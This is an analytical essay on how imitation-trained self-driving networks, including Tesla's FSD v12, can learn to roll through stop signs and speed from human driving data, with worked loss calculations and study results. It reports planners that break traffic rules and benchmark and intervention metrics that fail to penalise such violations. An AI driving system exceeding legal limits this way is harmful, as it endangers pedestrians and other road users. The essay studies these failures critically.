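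Neither study isolates slow rolls. A driver who passed a stop sign at 3 mph might honestly tell the police that the car had stopped, and Feest thought that some drivers may experience a roll as a full stop. Instrumented cars avoid this problem, but the researchers in the InTrans article mostly grouped rolling stops with full ones. They found that drivers in 38 crashes, near-crashes and similar events were more likely not to have stopped at all. This is evidence against ignoring the sign, but it is little evidence about rolling past it at walking pace.

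Replacing stop signs with yield signs comes closer to testing the risk of rolling stops, since it makes rolling legal. CMF Clearinghouse's *Convert stop control to yield control*, an entry in a database of road-safety measures, cites a 1989 study that estimated 2.27 times as many crashes after the change. The standard error is 0.7, which gives a conventional 95% range of about 0.9 to 3.6, and the database also lists a larger, adjusted error of 1.26. The estimate suggests that the change increases crashes, but it is also consistent with no effect. Drivers may also pass a yield sign much faster than 5.6 mph, so the comparison probably overstates the risk of a slow roll.

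Adding stop signs seems to help a great deal. According to CMF Clearinghouse's *Convert minor-road stop control to all-way stop control*, crashes fell by 68% when North Carolina changed 53 intersections from two-way to all-way stops. Many drivers there presumably rolled through the new signs, as drivers do elsewhere, so much of the benefit may come from everyone slowing down. If engineers picked intersections after unusually bad years, some of the decline would have happened anyway.

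Defenders of rolling stops sometimes point to cyclists. Idaho has let cyclists treat stop signs as yield signs since 1982, and eight other states and Washington, D.C. have adopted similar laws. In a three-day pilot count of 2,616 cyclists in 2014, 19% stopped completely. The research found no reliable evidence that rolling made them less safe, but a count that short could easily miss an increase in rare crashes.

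Even strong evidence about cyclists might not apply to drivers. Cyclists have no roof pillars or bonnet blocking their view, and restarting from rest takes physical effort. They also bear most of the risk of their mistakes, whereas a driver who fails to see a pedestrian can injure someone else. A 2,000 kg car at 5.6 mph has about seven times the kinetic energy of a cyclist and bicycle with a combined weight of 90 kg at 10 mph.

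### What is usual, legal and safe

People who argue about rolling stops often confuse what drivers usually do, what the law requires, and what keeps the risk of injury low. Rolling at 2 mph through an empty intersection with a clear view is common but illegal, and it may be nearly as safe as stopping. A driver who stops fully and then pulls out in front of a cyclist has obeyed the rule about stopping but still endangered the cyclist.

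Tesla customers complained about losing the rolling-stop function largely because rolling stops are common. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation* (2023), a study of Tesla users, one participant called rolling stops "natural" in some places and said full stops made the drive feel less natural. Another said that almost everyone rolls through a clear intersection and reported using FSD Beta less since the change. These complaints about comfort and delay are reasonable, but they are not evidence that rolling is safe.

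Weak enforcement helps explain why drivers' usual behavior differs from what the law requires. In 1966, only 617 of the 22,158 citations for moving violations in Berkeley were for stop signs. Feest suggested that a "living law" might permit rolling stops even though the written law forbade them, and 76% of the drivers complied with that looser standard. The written law still applies when a police officer issues a ticket.

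Recordings of customers' driving directly show only how people usually drive. Engineers can check whether a driver broke the law by looking at the car's speed and its position relative to the stop line. They can rarely tell from a single recording whether the driver was safe, because nearly all rolling stops, even careless ones, end without a crash.

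## How a network trained on human driving learns to break the rule

A network trained on recordings of human driving can learn to roll through stop signs without anyone programming it to, even when the training works exactly as intended. Tesla's cars, by contrast, did so in 2020 only after Tesla's engineers wrote a function for it.

The simplest method is behaviour cloning, in which the network predicts what the driver did from what the car observed at one moment of a recording. The 2026 survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* traces imitation learning for automated driving to ALVINN, an early neural network that turned raw camera images into steering commands.

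### The behaviour-cloning objective

Training needs a single number that measures how far the network is from the drivers. Engineers call it the loss, and training adjusts the network to make it smaller. A common version is

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log q(aᵢ | oᵢ; θ)

where

- N is the number of recorded moments, and i counts through them;
- oᵢ is what the car observed at moment i, such as the camera images and its own speed;
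- aᵢ is the action the human driver took at that moment;
- θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network;
- q(aᵢ | oᵢ; θ) is the probability the network gives to the driver's action after receiving that observation.

The loss would be zero if the network gave the driver's action a probability of 1 at every moment. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 for that moment, and 0.01 adds 4.6. Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025) trained a planner with this kind of loss in *Plan-R1*. They first cut the recorded paths into short standard movements so that the network could assign a probability to each one.

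To find the best possible network, take all the recorded moments that show the same situation, o. Let p(a | o) be the share of drivers who took action a there. The average loss in that situation is

−Σₐ p(a | o) log q(a | o) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The term H(p) = −Σ p log p measures how much the drivers differed from each other and does not depend on the network. The term KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(q/p)⁻¹ measures the mismatch between the network and the drivers. Because log x ≤ x − 1, we have −KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(q/p) ≤ Σ (q − p) = 0, so the mismatch is never negative. It is zero only when q equals p for every action, so the best solution gives each action the same probability with which human drivers chose it in that situation.

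Real scenes never repeat exactly, so a network has to treat similar scenes alike. It therefore only approximates these shares, but training moves it towards them.

The formula contains no term for the law or for harm, so both can affect the result only through what the drivers did. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that imitation objectives measure agreement with the demonstrations and do not assess compliance with traffic rules. Researchers usually call the demonstrator "the expert", which obscures this a little. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the aim as closely replicating the expert's behaviour, for example by matching the expert's distribution of actions. If the expert is a commuter who rolls through stop signs,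 the network is trained to do the same.

Dagda and colleagues use another common loss, the squared error, for the throttle and steering. The network predicts one action, âᵢ, and the loss is the average of (âᵢ − aᵢ)² over the recorded moments. Suppose a driver passed a stop sign at 2 m/s. A network that predicts a full stop is off by 2 m/s, so its squared error is 4. A network that predicts 4 m/s (about 9 mph) has the same squared error, so the loss penalizes obeying the law as much as driving through at twice the driver's speed.

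### A thousand clips of an all-way stop

Suppose engineers have 1,000 clips of cars passing all-way stops with nobody else around. In 5 clips the driver stops fully, and in the other 995 the driver rolls through at about 2 m/s, or 4.5 mph. This split assumes Tesla's figure of 0.5% is right, although most counts of real drivers show a higher share of full stops. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the network predicts only the car's lowest speed at the sign.

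Under squared-error training, the network looks for the speed c that minimises

0.005 × (c − 0)² + 0.995 × (c − 2)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives c = 0.995 × 2 = 1.99 m/s, which is the average of the recorded speeds. The car rolls every time, 0.01 m/s slower than the drivers who rolled. Its loss is 0.0199, while a car that always stopped would have a loss of 3.98, which is 200 times as high, so training would push it away from lawful driving.

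Networks trained with the probability loss learn the distribution instead, which is 0.5% for a full stop and 99.5% for a roll. Engineers must then choose how to turn the distribution into an action. If the car samples from it, acting at random with those probabilities, it stops fully about 5 times in 1,000. If it always takes the most likely action, it never stops fully.

The methods differ more when drivers are divided. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with 600 full stops and 400 rolls.

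| How the car chooses | 5 of 1,000 drivers stop | 600 of 1,000 drivers stop |
|---|---|---|
| Squared-error prediction | Always rolls, at 1.99 m/s | Always rolls, at 0.8 m/s |
| Sampling from the distribution | Stops about 0.5% of the time | Stops about 60% of the time |
| Likeliest action | Always rolls | Always stops |

Squared-error training does worst here. Even when most drivers stop, it averages the stops with the rolls and produces a speed that no driver in the clips chose. It would produce a full stop only if every driver stopped. Choosing the most likely action can improve on the drivers, since the network would stop every time if 60% of them did. But full stops are rare in the original clips, so a network trained on those would never stop.

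A network's output also depends on what it observes, so it can learn when people stop as well as how often. Most drivers in the Omaha recordings stopped fully when other vehicles were crossing, and few did when none were. A network that learned this pattern and took the most likely action would stop for crossing traffic and roll through when the road was clear. This might look like good judgement to a passenger, and it would be an accurate prediction of what drivers do.

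### More recordings of the same habit

With 10,000 clips from the same population, engineers would expect about 50 full stops and 9,950 rolls. The average speed would still be 1.99 m/s, the share of full stops would still be 0.5%, and the likeliest action would still be a roll. The larger sample only gives the network a more precise estimate of how often drivers roll, with the standard error on the 0.5% falling from about 0.22 percentage points with 1,000 clips to about 0.07 with 10,000.

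It helps to write each recorded speed as a sum:

recorded speed = lawful speed + shared habit + individual variation

The lawful speed at the sign is zero. The shared habit is how far drivers depart from it on average, which is 1.99 m/s in the example. Individual variation is each driver's difference from that average, so it averages zero across drivers. Averaging over N clips shrinks the effect of individual variation in proportion to 1/√N, but it doesn't reduce the shared habit, because the habit is present in every clip.

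This is why methods for coping with poor demonstrations may not help. Many of them look for inconsistency, reasonably assuming that people make different mistakes but do the right thing in similar ways. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes one such method, BCND, which in practice learns to copy people's actions where they are consistent and ignores them where they vary a lot. At an empty all-way stop in the example, rolling through is the consistent behavior, so a method like this would probably discard the 5 full stops as noise.

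Recording a wider range of drivers helps only if the new drivers behave differently. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) proposes learning from the cars around the recording vehicle as well as from its own driver, and favours informative and diverse trajectories. This would supply many more examples of unusual manoeuvres, but at a stop sign it would mostly add the habits of ordinary motorists.

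Networks can also make mistakes in situations that are rare in the training data, and these mistakes are easy to confuse with habits copied from drivers. Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues point out in *RedLight-VLA* (2026) that most frames in a driving log show a car holding its lane at a steady speed. If hard braking makes up 2% of the frames, it contributes a similarly small share of the averaged loss, and the network may learn it badly even though the drivers braked correctly. In their tests on recorded driving, a cloned network planned to overshoot the stop line at a red light 7.3% of the time. Changes to the training, including extra weight on braking and accelerating, reduced this to 6.8%.

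Drivers presumably stopped at nearly all of those red lights, so the network's examples were mostly good but too few. More examples would help there, because they would show the right behaviour. At a stop sign that 99.5% of drivers roll through, the network could learn perfectly from every example and still break the rule.

### Inferring what drivers want

A network could instead be trained to infer what drivers were trying to achieve. This method, inverse reinforcement learning, searches for a reward (a number that scores behaviour) that would explain what the drivers did. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward and searches for behaviour that scores highly. A planner can then use the inferred reward to choose actions in situations the drivers never met.

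A driver who rolls through a stop sign presumably wants to arrive safely and doesn't value breaking the law for its own sake, but this method has to infer the reward from the driver's behaviour alone. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a review, describes the goal as a reward under which the planned behaviour mimics the demonstrations as closely as possible. A reward that made the car stop at empty intersections would not meet that goal if the drivers in the demonstrations rolled through them.

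The 1,000 clips show how large the inferred preference would be. A standard version of the method assumes that people choose an option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. With two options, rolling and stopping, the fit must satisfy

e^(reward for rolling − reward for stopping) = 0.995 / 0.005 = 199

The reward for rolling is therefore higher by ln 199, or about 5.3. A planner that maximises this reward rolls at every clear all-way stop, just like a cloned network that takes the most likely action.

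The exponential rule allows for mistakes, in which people choose the option with the lower reward, but it treats them as random. Drivers with no preference would roll half the time, and drivers who preferred stopping would roll less often than that. Under this model, 995 rolls in 1,000 clips can only mean that drivers want to roll.

To reach a different conclusion, engineers would have to model a systematic error, such as a habit that pulls drivers towards rolling regardless of what they value. Suppose drivers would on reflection prefer a full stop by 1 unit of reward, but habit adds 6.3 units in favour of rolling. The model again predicts that drivers roll 99.5% of the time, so the recordings fit both explanations equally well, and engineers would need other information to choose between them. The traffic code is an obvious source, but the rule would then come entirely from the code.

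*TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a working planner that includes an inferred reward. A search program generates up to 100 candidate paths, and a network trained on 1,360 hours of human driving picks the most human-like one. In training, the correct answer for each scene is the candidate closest to what the driver did, excluding any that would hit another road user. A candidate that breaks a traffic rule without hitting anyone can still be the correct answer.

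The results on speeding are mixed. In one simulator, on a scale where 0 means no speeding and 1 means a lot, the search program alone scored 0.28, and adding the human-likeness network lowered this to 0.20. In a more detailed simulator, the same addition raised the average time above the speed limit from 3.8 to 5.0 seconds per run. The search program's hand-written reward penalises driving below the limit as much as driving above it, so it only weakly discouraged speeding. Human examples can evidently improve compliance when the hand-written rule is badly chosen.

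### Drift and misleading cues

Behaviour cloning has two better-known weaknesses, and neither of them explains an inherited rolling stop.

One is drift into unfamiliar situations. Human drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so their recordings contain few examples of recovering from the edge of it. If a cloned network steers slightly wrong, the car moves to a position with fewer recorded examples, and the network's next prediction is likely to be worse. Suppose the car has a probability ε of leaving familiar situations at each of T steps and never recovers. An error at step t spoils the remaining T − t steps, so the expected number of bad steps is roughly εT²/2. For a one-minute drive with ten decisions a second and ε = 0.0001, that is about 18 bad steps, compared with 0.06 if the network could recover immediately.

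Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger and tested it on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. Engineers let the network drive, ask an expert what it should have done in the situations it reached, add the answers to the training data, and repeat. This teaches the network to recover from its own mistakes, but it doesn't correct a rolling stop if the expert also rolls through stop signs, because the new training data will contain the same behavior.

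The other weakness is reliance on misleading cues, which de Haan and colleagues (2019) called causal misidentification in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* that the network relies on something that accompanies the expert's actions without causing them. It then has a low loss in training but drives badly when it controls the car.

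The driver's previous action is a common cue of this kind, according to *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). People rarely change what they are doing from one tenth of a second to the next, so a network can predict most recorded actions well by repeating the last one. A network that learns to do this might wait at a stop sign indefinitely, because a car that was stationary a moment ago is usually still stationary.

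A network that has learned the rolling stop from human drivers performs it in a familiar situation, because the recordings contain many empty intersections. It also responds to the right causes, since drivers slow down because of the sign and carry on because there is no traffic. Removing every misleading cue would make the network predict human drivers more accurately, so it would roll through stop signs more reliably. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar distinction, listing dataset bias and the lack of a causal model as separate limits of behavior cloning.

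In *ChauffeurNet*, an early large-scale attempt at cloning human driving, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) of the self-driving company Waymo found that 30 million examples were not enough for pure cloning to handle complex driving. Their network had an easier task than ALVINN's, because a separate perception system processed the camera input first and a separate controller carried out the planned path.

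To deal with drift, Bansal and colleagues perturbed the recorded driving so that the network also trained on situations that had gone wrong. They also added losses that penalised undesirable events and encouraged progress. The resulting model drove a real car. The added losses are more relevant to rolling stops than the perturbations are, because they score the network on something other than agreement with a human. But the researchers were trying to make the car robust, and their result is not evidence about whether it inherited illegal habits.

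### Experiments on inherited violations

The clearest recent evidence concerns speeding. Tang and colleagues found speeding in over 10% of the training scenes in nuPlan, a public collection of more than 1,300 hours of driving in four cities. Tomov and colleagues describe the drivers in the Las Vegas part of the collection as experts operating test vehicles by hand, so speeding is not just a problem with careless customers. *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 1.3% of road users in nuPlan's training data exceeded 14 m/s, but it uses that threshold everywhere, regardless of the local limit.

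Tang and colleagues ran two existing planners that had learned only from demonstrations, PLUTO and Diffusion Planner, in a scene where the recorded driver exceeded the speed limit. Both sped as the driver had. One scene cannot show how often this happens, but the researchers also tested their own planner on a standard set of scenes, before and after a second stage of training. The planner only imitated drivers in the first stage, then practised in simulation in the second, earning rewards for avoiding collisions and keeping to the speed limit, among other things.

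| Training | Speed-limit score (out of 100) | Progress score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 96.57 | 91.64 |
| Imitation, then rewards (standard method) | 99.65 | 94.11 |
| Imitation, then rewards (the researchers' variant) | 99.45 | 91.94 |

The imitation-only planner fell 3.43 points short of a perfect speed-limit score. Adding the rewards removed 84% to 90% of that shortfall, and the planner made slightly more progress along its route. The imitation-only planner had therefore learned to exceed the limit even though it could have kept to it without losing progress by this measure.

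This is good but not conclusive evidence that imitation passes on speeding, because the planner might have exceeded the limit partly through ordinary prediction errors, which practice in a simulator would also reduce. A stricter test would train the same network twice, once on all the recordings and once without the speeding scenes, and compare the results. The score of 96.57 is not a percentage of drives, so it doesn't mean the planner sped on 3.43% of them.

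The evidence is less direct for stop signs. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested two publicly available driving networks, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, in three-dimensional reconstructions of recorded streets with vehicles and traffic signs added. A network passed if its planned path held the car at a standstill within 5 metres before the stop line. AutoVLA passed 10.0% of the time and ReCogDrive never did. After four rounds of training on demonstrations from a rule-based program that always stopped, the rates were 89.7% and 66.7%.

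A pass rate of 0% may mean that the network saw almost no stop signs in training, which is a simpler explanation than a copied habit. The researchers designed their method for situations missing from the available recordings, and with hardly any examples of stop signs, the network would have had no habit to copy. The extra training raised ReCogDrive's rate of full stops from zero to two-thirds, but the rate at which it gave way to other vehicles barely changed, from 58.8% to 59.2%. Stopping at the line and giving way seem to be largely separate skills for this network, so a low score on one is weak evidence of how it learned the other.

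Dagda and colleagues measured compliance with rules from the British Highway Code on speed, following distance and priority for vulnerable road users. Their network passed 92.9% of the checks after imitation and 97.6% after further training with rewards for following the rules. The improvement resembles the one in *Plan-R1*, but the demonstrations came from a driving simulator, not from people on public roads, so the failures in the first stage can't be human habits. They show that an imitating network breaks some rules because it imitates imperfectly.

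A network can even develop something close to the human habit without human examples. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a network trained by self-play, in which copies of one network control many vehicles at once and learn from rewards. The rewards covered red lights but not stop signs, and the network often violated stop signs. Recordings of 117 violations showed that it did stop at these intersections, but only when another vehicle was approaching. In 24% of the violations, it had stopped to give way, but before or after the sign.

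Drivers in Berkeley and Omaha behaved in much the same way, probably because the people and the network had similar incentives. Stopping takes time, a collision is very harmful, and almost nothing happens to a driver who rolls through an empty intersection. So a car that stops only for traffic may have learned to do so from a reward that left out the stop sign, rather than by copying human drivers.

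Some developers now avoid human trajectories altogether. *DriveZero* (2026), a report from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, argues that a system that imitates human drivers is limited by the quality and coverage of the recorded driving. The company trained a teacher network by reinforcement learning in simulated traffic, then trained a camera-based network to imitate the teacher. On the NAVSIM benchmark, the camera-based network scored 95.3 and the human drivers scored 94.8. By that benchmark's measures, at least, good driving doesn't require human trajectories. The self-play result suggests that a system trained without them would still need an explicit reward for stopping at stop signs.

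Benchmarks may also hide violations that a network has learned from human drivers. The second version of NAVSIM scores a planned path on criteria including avoiding collisions, staying on the road, driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights. But as *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains, it ignores the penalty for a violation if the human driver in the recording committed the same one. This is meant to reduce false penalties, according to *CLOVER* (2026). It is sensible when, for instance, the driver had to enter the oncoming lane to get around a parked lorry. But the filter applies whether or not the driver had a good reason, so a network that ran a red light where the human had also run it would lose no points.

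## Tesla's change to a learned driver and its retrained stops

When Tesla removed the rolling-stop function in early 2022, most of the software's driving decisions still came from code that engineers had written by hand. Over the next two years, Tesla replaced that code with a neural network trained on human driving. In a demonstration of the new software in August 2023, the car again rolled through a stop sign, although the software no longer had a function for doing so.

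### From version 11 to version 12

According to Kothari, Musk said that version 11 of FSD had more than 300,000 lines of C++ for controlling the car, including explicit code for roundabouts, and that version 12 had "basically none of that".

Tesla made the change in stages. In a passage of Isaacson's biography that Greenspun quotes, the Tesla engineer Dhaval Shroff describes an intermediate design in which rules still helped determine the car's path, but Tesla was "also relying on a neural network" that had learned from millions of examples of human driving. By early 2023 the project had analysed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars. The team found that the network worked poorly until it had trained on at least a million clips and started to become very good after a million and a half.

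Those figures are hard to reconcile. Ten million frames from a million clips is ten frames per clip, or less than a third of a second of video at the cameras' 36 frames a second. Tesla may have kept only a few frames from each clip, or the numbers may come from different dates. Either way, the team thought imitation began to work at that scale.

The release notes for version 12, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, describe "a single end-to-end neural network trained on millions of video clips". An end-to-end network turns camera input into driving actions without a hand-written planner. The notes apply this only to city streets, where most stop signs are, so older software presumably still drove on highways. Only Tesla employees had version 12 until early 2024, when the first public testers received it, according to Drive Tesla Canada.

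### The August 2023 demonstration

Musk live-streamed a drive with version 12 on Friday 25 August 2023, months before any customer had it. A Model S drove through Palo Alto, California, for 45 minutes with Musk behind the wheel and Elluswamy, who led the Autopilot software team, beside him. Musk stressed throughout that nobody had programmed the car's behavior. EV A2Z quotes him as saying, "There is no line of code that says stop at a stop sign." He said there was also no instruction to wait a set number of seconds, and that the car was "just doing what people do".

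At one intersection the car slowed for a stop sign but drove over the painted line without stopping. Elluswamy then said that 0.5% of people stop. According to Kothari, Musk said Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. Musk presumably meant NHTSA, since both of Tesla's recalls over stop signs had followed discussions with that agency.

Another viewer's forum post, *Elon Musk's Sneak Peek at Tesla Full Self-Driving V12, “Nothing But Nets”*, also says the car had learned a "California creep" and predicts trouble with regulators over it. Tesla had promised in its 2022 recall filing to keep the rolling-stop function out of later releases. If the network had learned the same behaviour from drivers, Tesla would have kept that promise only in the narrow sense that the original function was gone.

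Musk's remark is the best public evidence that Tesla's network learned rolling stops from people. If imitation alone had produced full stops, Tesla would not have needed to add special training for them. But the remark doesn't show how common rolling was in the clips, because squared-error training can produce a roll even when most drivers stopped. That would still require some drivers to have rolled, so the behaviour would have come from human driving either way.

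The car's failure to stop is weaker evidence, because it happened after at least some of the special training. That training may have been unfinished, or it may have worked at most signs but not this one. Tesla has not published a comparison of the network before and after the training, which would show how much of the habit it had originally. Musk also did not explain the training method. An obvious one would be to give extra weight to the rare clips of full stops.

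About twenty minutes into the drive, the car also lurched forward and started to run a red light, and Musk had to take over, according to Vice's *Elon Musk Stops Self-Driving Tesla From Lurching Into Intersection In Demo*. The network had probably misread the signal rather than copied another human habit, because drivers commonly roll past stop signs but few set off into an intersection from a red light.

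### How Tesla selects clips

Musk has described customers as teachers since at least 2015, when he said that each driver using Autopilot was in effect an "expert trainer" (Fortune, 2015). Taken literally, this would mean the software learns every customer's habits, but Tesla's later accounts describe a narrower process. The cars save some clips, people judge some of those, and engineers decide what to train on.

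The first selection of clips has to be automatic. In a 2025 conference talk, Elluswamy said that the fleet could supply 500 years of driving every day and that most of it was boring. He said Tesla used triggers to decide what to collect. A trigger is a condition that makes a car save a clip, and hard braking would be a natural one. An uneventful roll through an empty intersection would set off few triggers of that kind, though Tesla could easily write one for stop signs.

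People can watch only a small fraction of what the cars could send. Five hundred years is about 4.4 million hours. Reuters (2026) reported that Tesla's Utah office had about 300 data labelers, who mark up video for training, by the time the company's robotaxis launched in Austin in June 2025. If all 300 only watched video for eight hours a day, they would get through 2,400 hours, or about one hour in every 1,800. Tesla has labelers elsewhere too, but even ten times as many would get through only about one hour in every 180.

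Isaacson's book gives the most specific account of how people then judged the clips. When asked whether the network would only be as good as an average driver, Shroff said no, "because we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well". Human labelers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, graded the videos. Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do", and Tesla trained the network on the videos that met that standard.

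This account comes from inside Tesla, and other evidence supports parts of it. During the 2023 demonstration, Musk said that data quality mattered a great deal and that large amounts of mediocre data did not improve the driving. Former labelers told Reuters that they annotated both good and bad driving and reported problems to engineers. It therefore seems safe to believe that people grade some clips, but it is less certain that a person graded every training clip, particularly as the number of clips grew into the millions.

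Even if Tesla applied the five-star standard carefully, it was a poor filter for rolling stops. Uber passengers, who rate their drivers, are likely to notice harsh braking, a wrong turn or a frightening merge. Few would take off a star because the car passed an empty all-way stop at walking pace, and some would prefer that to a jerky full stop. A labeler who grades whole clips may also approve one with a rolling stop because the driver handled a difficult left turn well a few seconds later.

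Such a filter would do little. In the earlier example of 1,000 clips, 5 drivers stop fully and 995 roll. If labelers rejected 100 of the rolls as careless because the driver was too fast or barely looked, the share of full stops would rise from 0.5% to about 0.56%. The network would still learn to roll through stop signs, but more carefully. To remove the habit, labelers would have to reject clips for breaking the law even when the driving was otherwise excellent, which would leave very few clips of stop signs.

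Tesla's need for special training suggests that its labelers were not removing every clip with a rolling stop in 2023. If they had been, the network would have had no rolling stops to copy.

### Instructions to data workers

In 2024 Business Insider published a report based on interviews with 17 current and former Tesla data workers. It is sometimes taken as proof that Tesla taught its cars to break the law. In the passage quoted in Jalopnik's *Tesla Workers Trained Autopilot To Ignore Road Signs*, seven workers said that Tesla seemed at times to take a relaxed view of traffic rules. Some said they were told to ignore "No Turn on Red" and "No U-Turn" signs. One former worker thought the idea was to make the system drive like a human and not like "a robot that's just following the rules".

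InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* summarises this as an instruction that the software should ignore those signs. The original wording, that workers "would not train the system to adhere to those signs", is weaker and could mean only that they left the signs unlabelled.

How much that matters depends on the software. With a hand-written planner, the rules may not account for an unlabelled type of sign, so the car would turn on red as if the sign were not there. An end-to-end network receives the image of the sign whether or not anyone has labelled it, and it can learn to obey the sign if the drivers in the clips did. If they often ignored it, the missing label removes one of the few chances somebody might have had to object. It is unclear from the summaries which version of the software the workers were labelling for.

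A manager might have dropped some signs simply to keep the task manageable, since one batch could include clips from several countries, each with its own road rules. The worker's explanation about driving like a human is a guess about the motive, as it began with "I think". InsideEVs includes no response from Tesla.

These reports don't mention stop signs, but they suggest that obeying the law was not a fixed requirement in Tesla's labelling. Other details also suggest this. Five former employees told Reuters that clips of FSD regularly showed speeding, which engineers and managers treated as a low priority. Four said that Tesla often started new labelling projects in response to news reports or social media posts about the software's mistakes. Business Insider had earlier found that workers were told to give priority to flaws that affected Musk or people who post videos of their drives.

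Reuters based its account on interviews with nine former labelers and a former engineer. It did not see the videos, and Tesla did not answer its detailed questions. Former employees may also remember the worst clips best. But if their description is broadly right, a driving habit that passengers like and nobody films would tend to stay in the software. Full stops got special attention because a regulator had asked for them.

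### Corrections by drivers

Customers can also influence the software by braking, steering or pressing the accelerator when they dislike what FSD is doing, because the car can record the situation and their response. This resembles DAgger, except that in DAgger an expert gives the correct action for every situation the network reaches, while a customer intervenes only when alarmed or annoyed enough, and gives no reason.

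When a driver presses the accelerator while the car is stopped at a stop sign, the recorded pedal movement could be the same whether or not the car made a mistake. The car may have hesitated long after its turn came, so the driver was correcting a real error. Or the car may have been driving correctly, and the driver was late for work or embarrassed by the queue behind. In that case, training on the correction would make the car drive worse.

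Drivers rarely correct the car during a rolling stop to make it stop fully. A driver who would have rolled through anyway will let the car do it, and the lack of a correction in the record looks like approval.

Here is an invented example. A car makes 500 full stops and 500 rolls at empty intersections. Drivers press the accelerator during 50 of the full stops and hit the brake during 5 of the rolls. Engineers train a network to estimate

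P(correction | what the car did)

and have the planner choose whatever has the lowest estimate. The estimate is 10% for a full stop and 1% for a roll, so the planner always rolls. It does so even though drivers accepted 90% of the full stops without complaint. The planner would switch to full stops only if drivers braked during rolls more often than they hurried the car along during stops, and the Tesla users who called full stops unnatural make that seem unlikely.

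A correction also has to apply to the right moments. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai et al., 2025) tests a method, on driving and robotic manipulation, that extends each human intervention to L predicted future moments. A larger L covers more of the dangerous situations that might follow, but makes wrong labels more likely, because the person might not have wanted the same thing a second or two later. For example, a driver who presses the accelerator because the crosswalk is empty would not press it after a pedestrian steps out. The method has no known connection to Tesla.

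There is good evidence that Tesla trains on at least some driver corrections. In 2022 it scored possible paths partly with a network trained on driver interventions. More recently, former labelers told Reuters that they had seen clips in which drivers took over at the last second because FSD had failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks. A former employee told Peterson, a reporter at The Information, that the Autopilot team had noticed problems when customers used FSD in San Francisco's Sunset District.

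The evidence doesn't cover drivers pressing the accelerator at a stop sign. Tesla has not said publicly how it treats these presses, and it could well filter them out or have people review them. Last-second takeovers to protect a pedestrian are a much better training signal, because the driver's reason is obvious from the video.

Driver corrections could favour rolling stops even if Tesla never trained on the corrections. Reuters reported that screens in Tesla's Utah office showed how many miles FSD drove between interventions. If an impatient driver's press of the accelerator counts as an intervention, a version that rolls smoothly through stop signs would look better on this measure than one that stops. Engineers who use the measure to choose between versions would then select for rolling stops without intending to.

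### What Tesla says its network imitates

Tesla gave European regulators a more flattering account in 2026, when it sought exemptions from UN Regulation 171, which sets requirements for driver-assistance systems. It sought them under an article of EU law that allows for new technology. Tesla's supporting document, *Article 39*, describes a network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". It lists control of "traffic rules and signals" among the "natural emergent properties of this learning", meaning abilities that appear through training without being programmed.

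The first claim, about which drivers were selected, is consistent with Isaacson's account of graded clips and may well be true of most of what the network learned. But a skilful, smooth and safe driver can still roll through stop signs, so choosing such drivers does not guarantee that the network will obey traffic law.

The second claim is harder to reconcile with what Musk said in 2023. At that time, imitation did not teach the car to obey one of the most basic traffic rules, and Tesla had to train that behavior separately. The 2026 statement could still be true, because Tesla may have chosen its clips more strictly since then and European cars run different software. But the earlier episode shows that people should not assume a car has learned a rule through imitation until someone has tested it.

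Tesla's document reports that cars using FSD (Supervised) had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road, than Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide figures do not control for weather, traffic density or time of day and are not causal estimates. They also measure the network and its human supervisor together. More importantly for rolling stops, collision rates are a poor measure of a habit that almost never ends in a collision. Tesla also reports a 99.2% pass rate at intersections in tests on fixed routes in six European cities. That result is more relevant, but its value depends on whether a slow roll counted as a failure.

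Tesla distinguishes safe driving from lawful driving. One exemption it requested would let the car exceed the detected speed limit in some traffic.

In 2025, Elluswamy argued more broadly for imitation. He wrote that self-driving cars constantly face small dilemmas, such as whether to avoid a puddle by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. A car that learns from people's driving, he argued, picks up values "aligned with what humans value", as quoted in Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*.

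This is persuasive for the puddle, because engineers would struggle to write a rule for every such case and most people would approve of what careful drivers do. But the recordings show what people did, which is not always what they would want others to do. Many drivers who roll through stop signs would want the car approaching their own children to stop. A network trained on their driving learns both exceptions, for the puddle and for the stop sign, in the same way.

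### Reinforcement learning since version 12

Tesla no longer relies on imitation alone. In April 2026 it released version 14.3, and the release notes, published by Electrek, list an upgrade to "the Reinforcement Learning (RL) stage" of training. An upgrade implies that the stage already existed, though the notes give no date for when Tesla added it. Reinforcement learning uses rewards, which engineers can use to teach the network behavior that the drivers in the training clips rarely showed.

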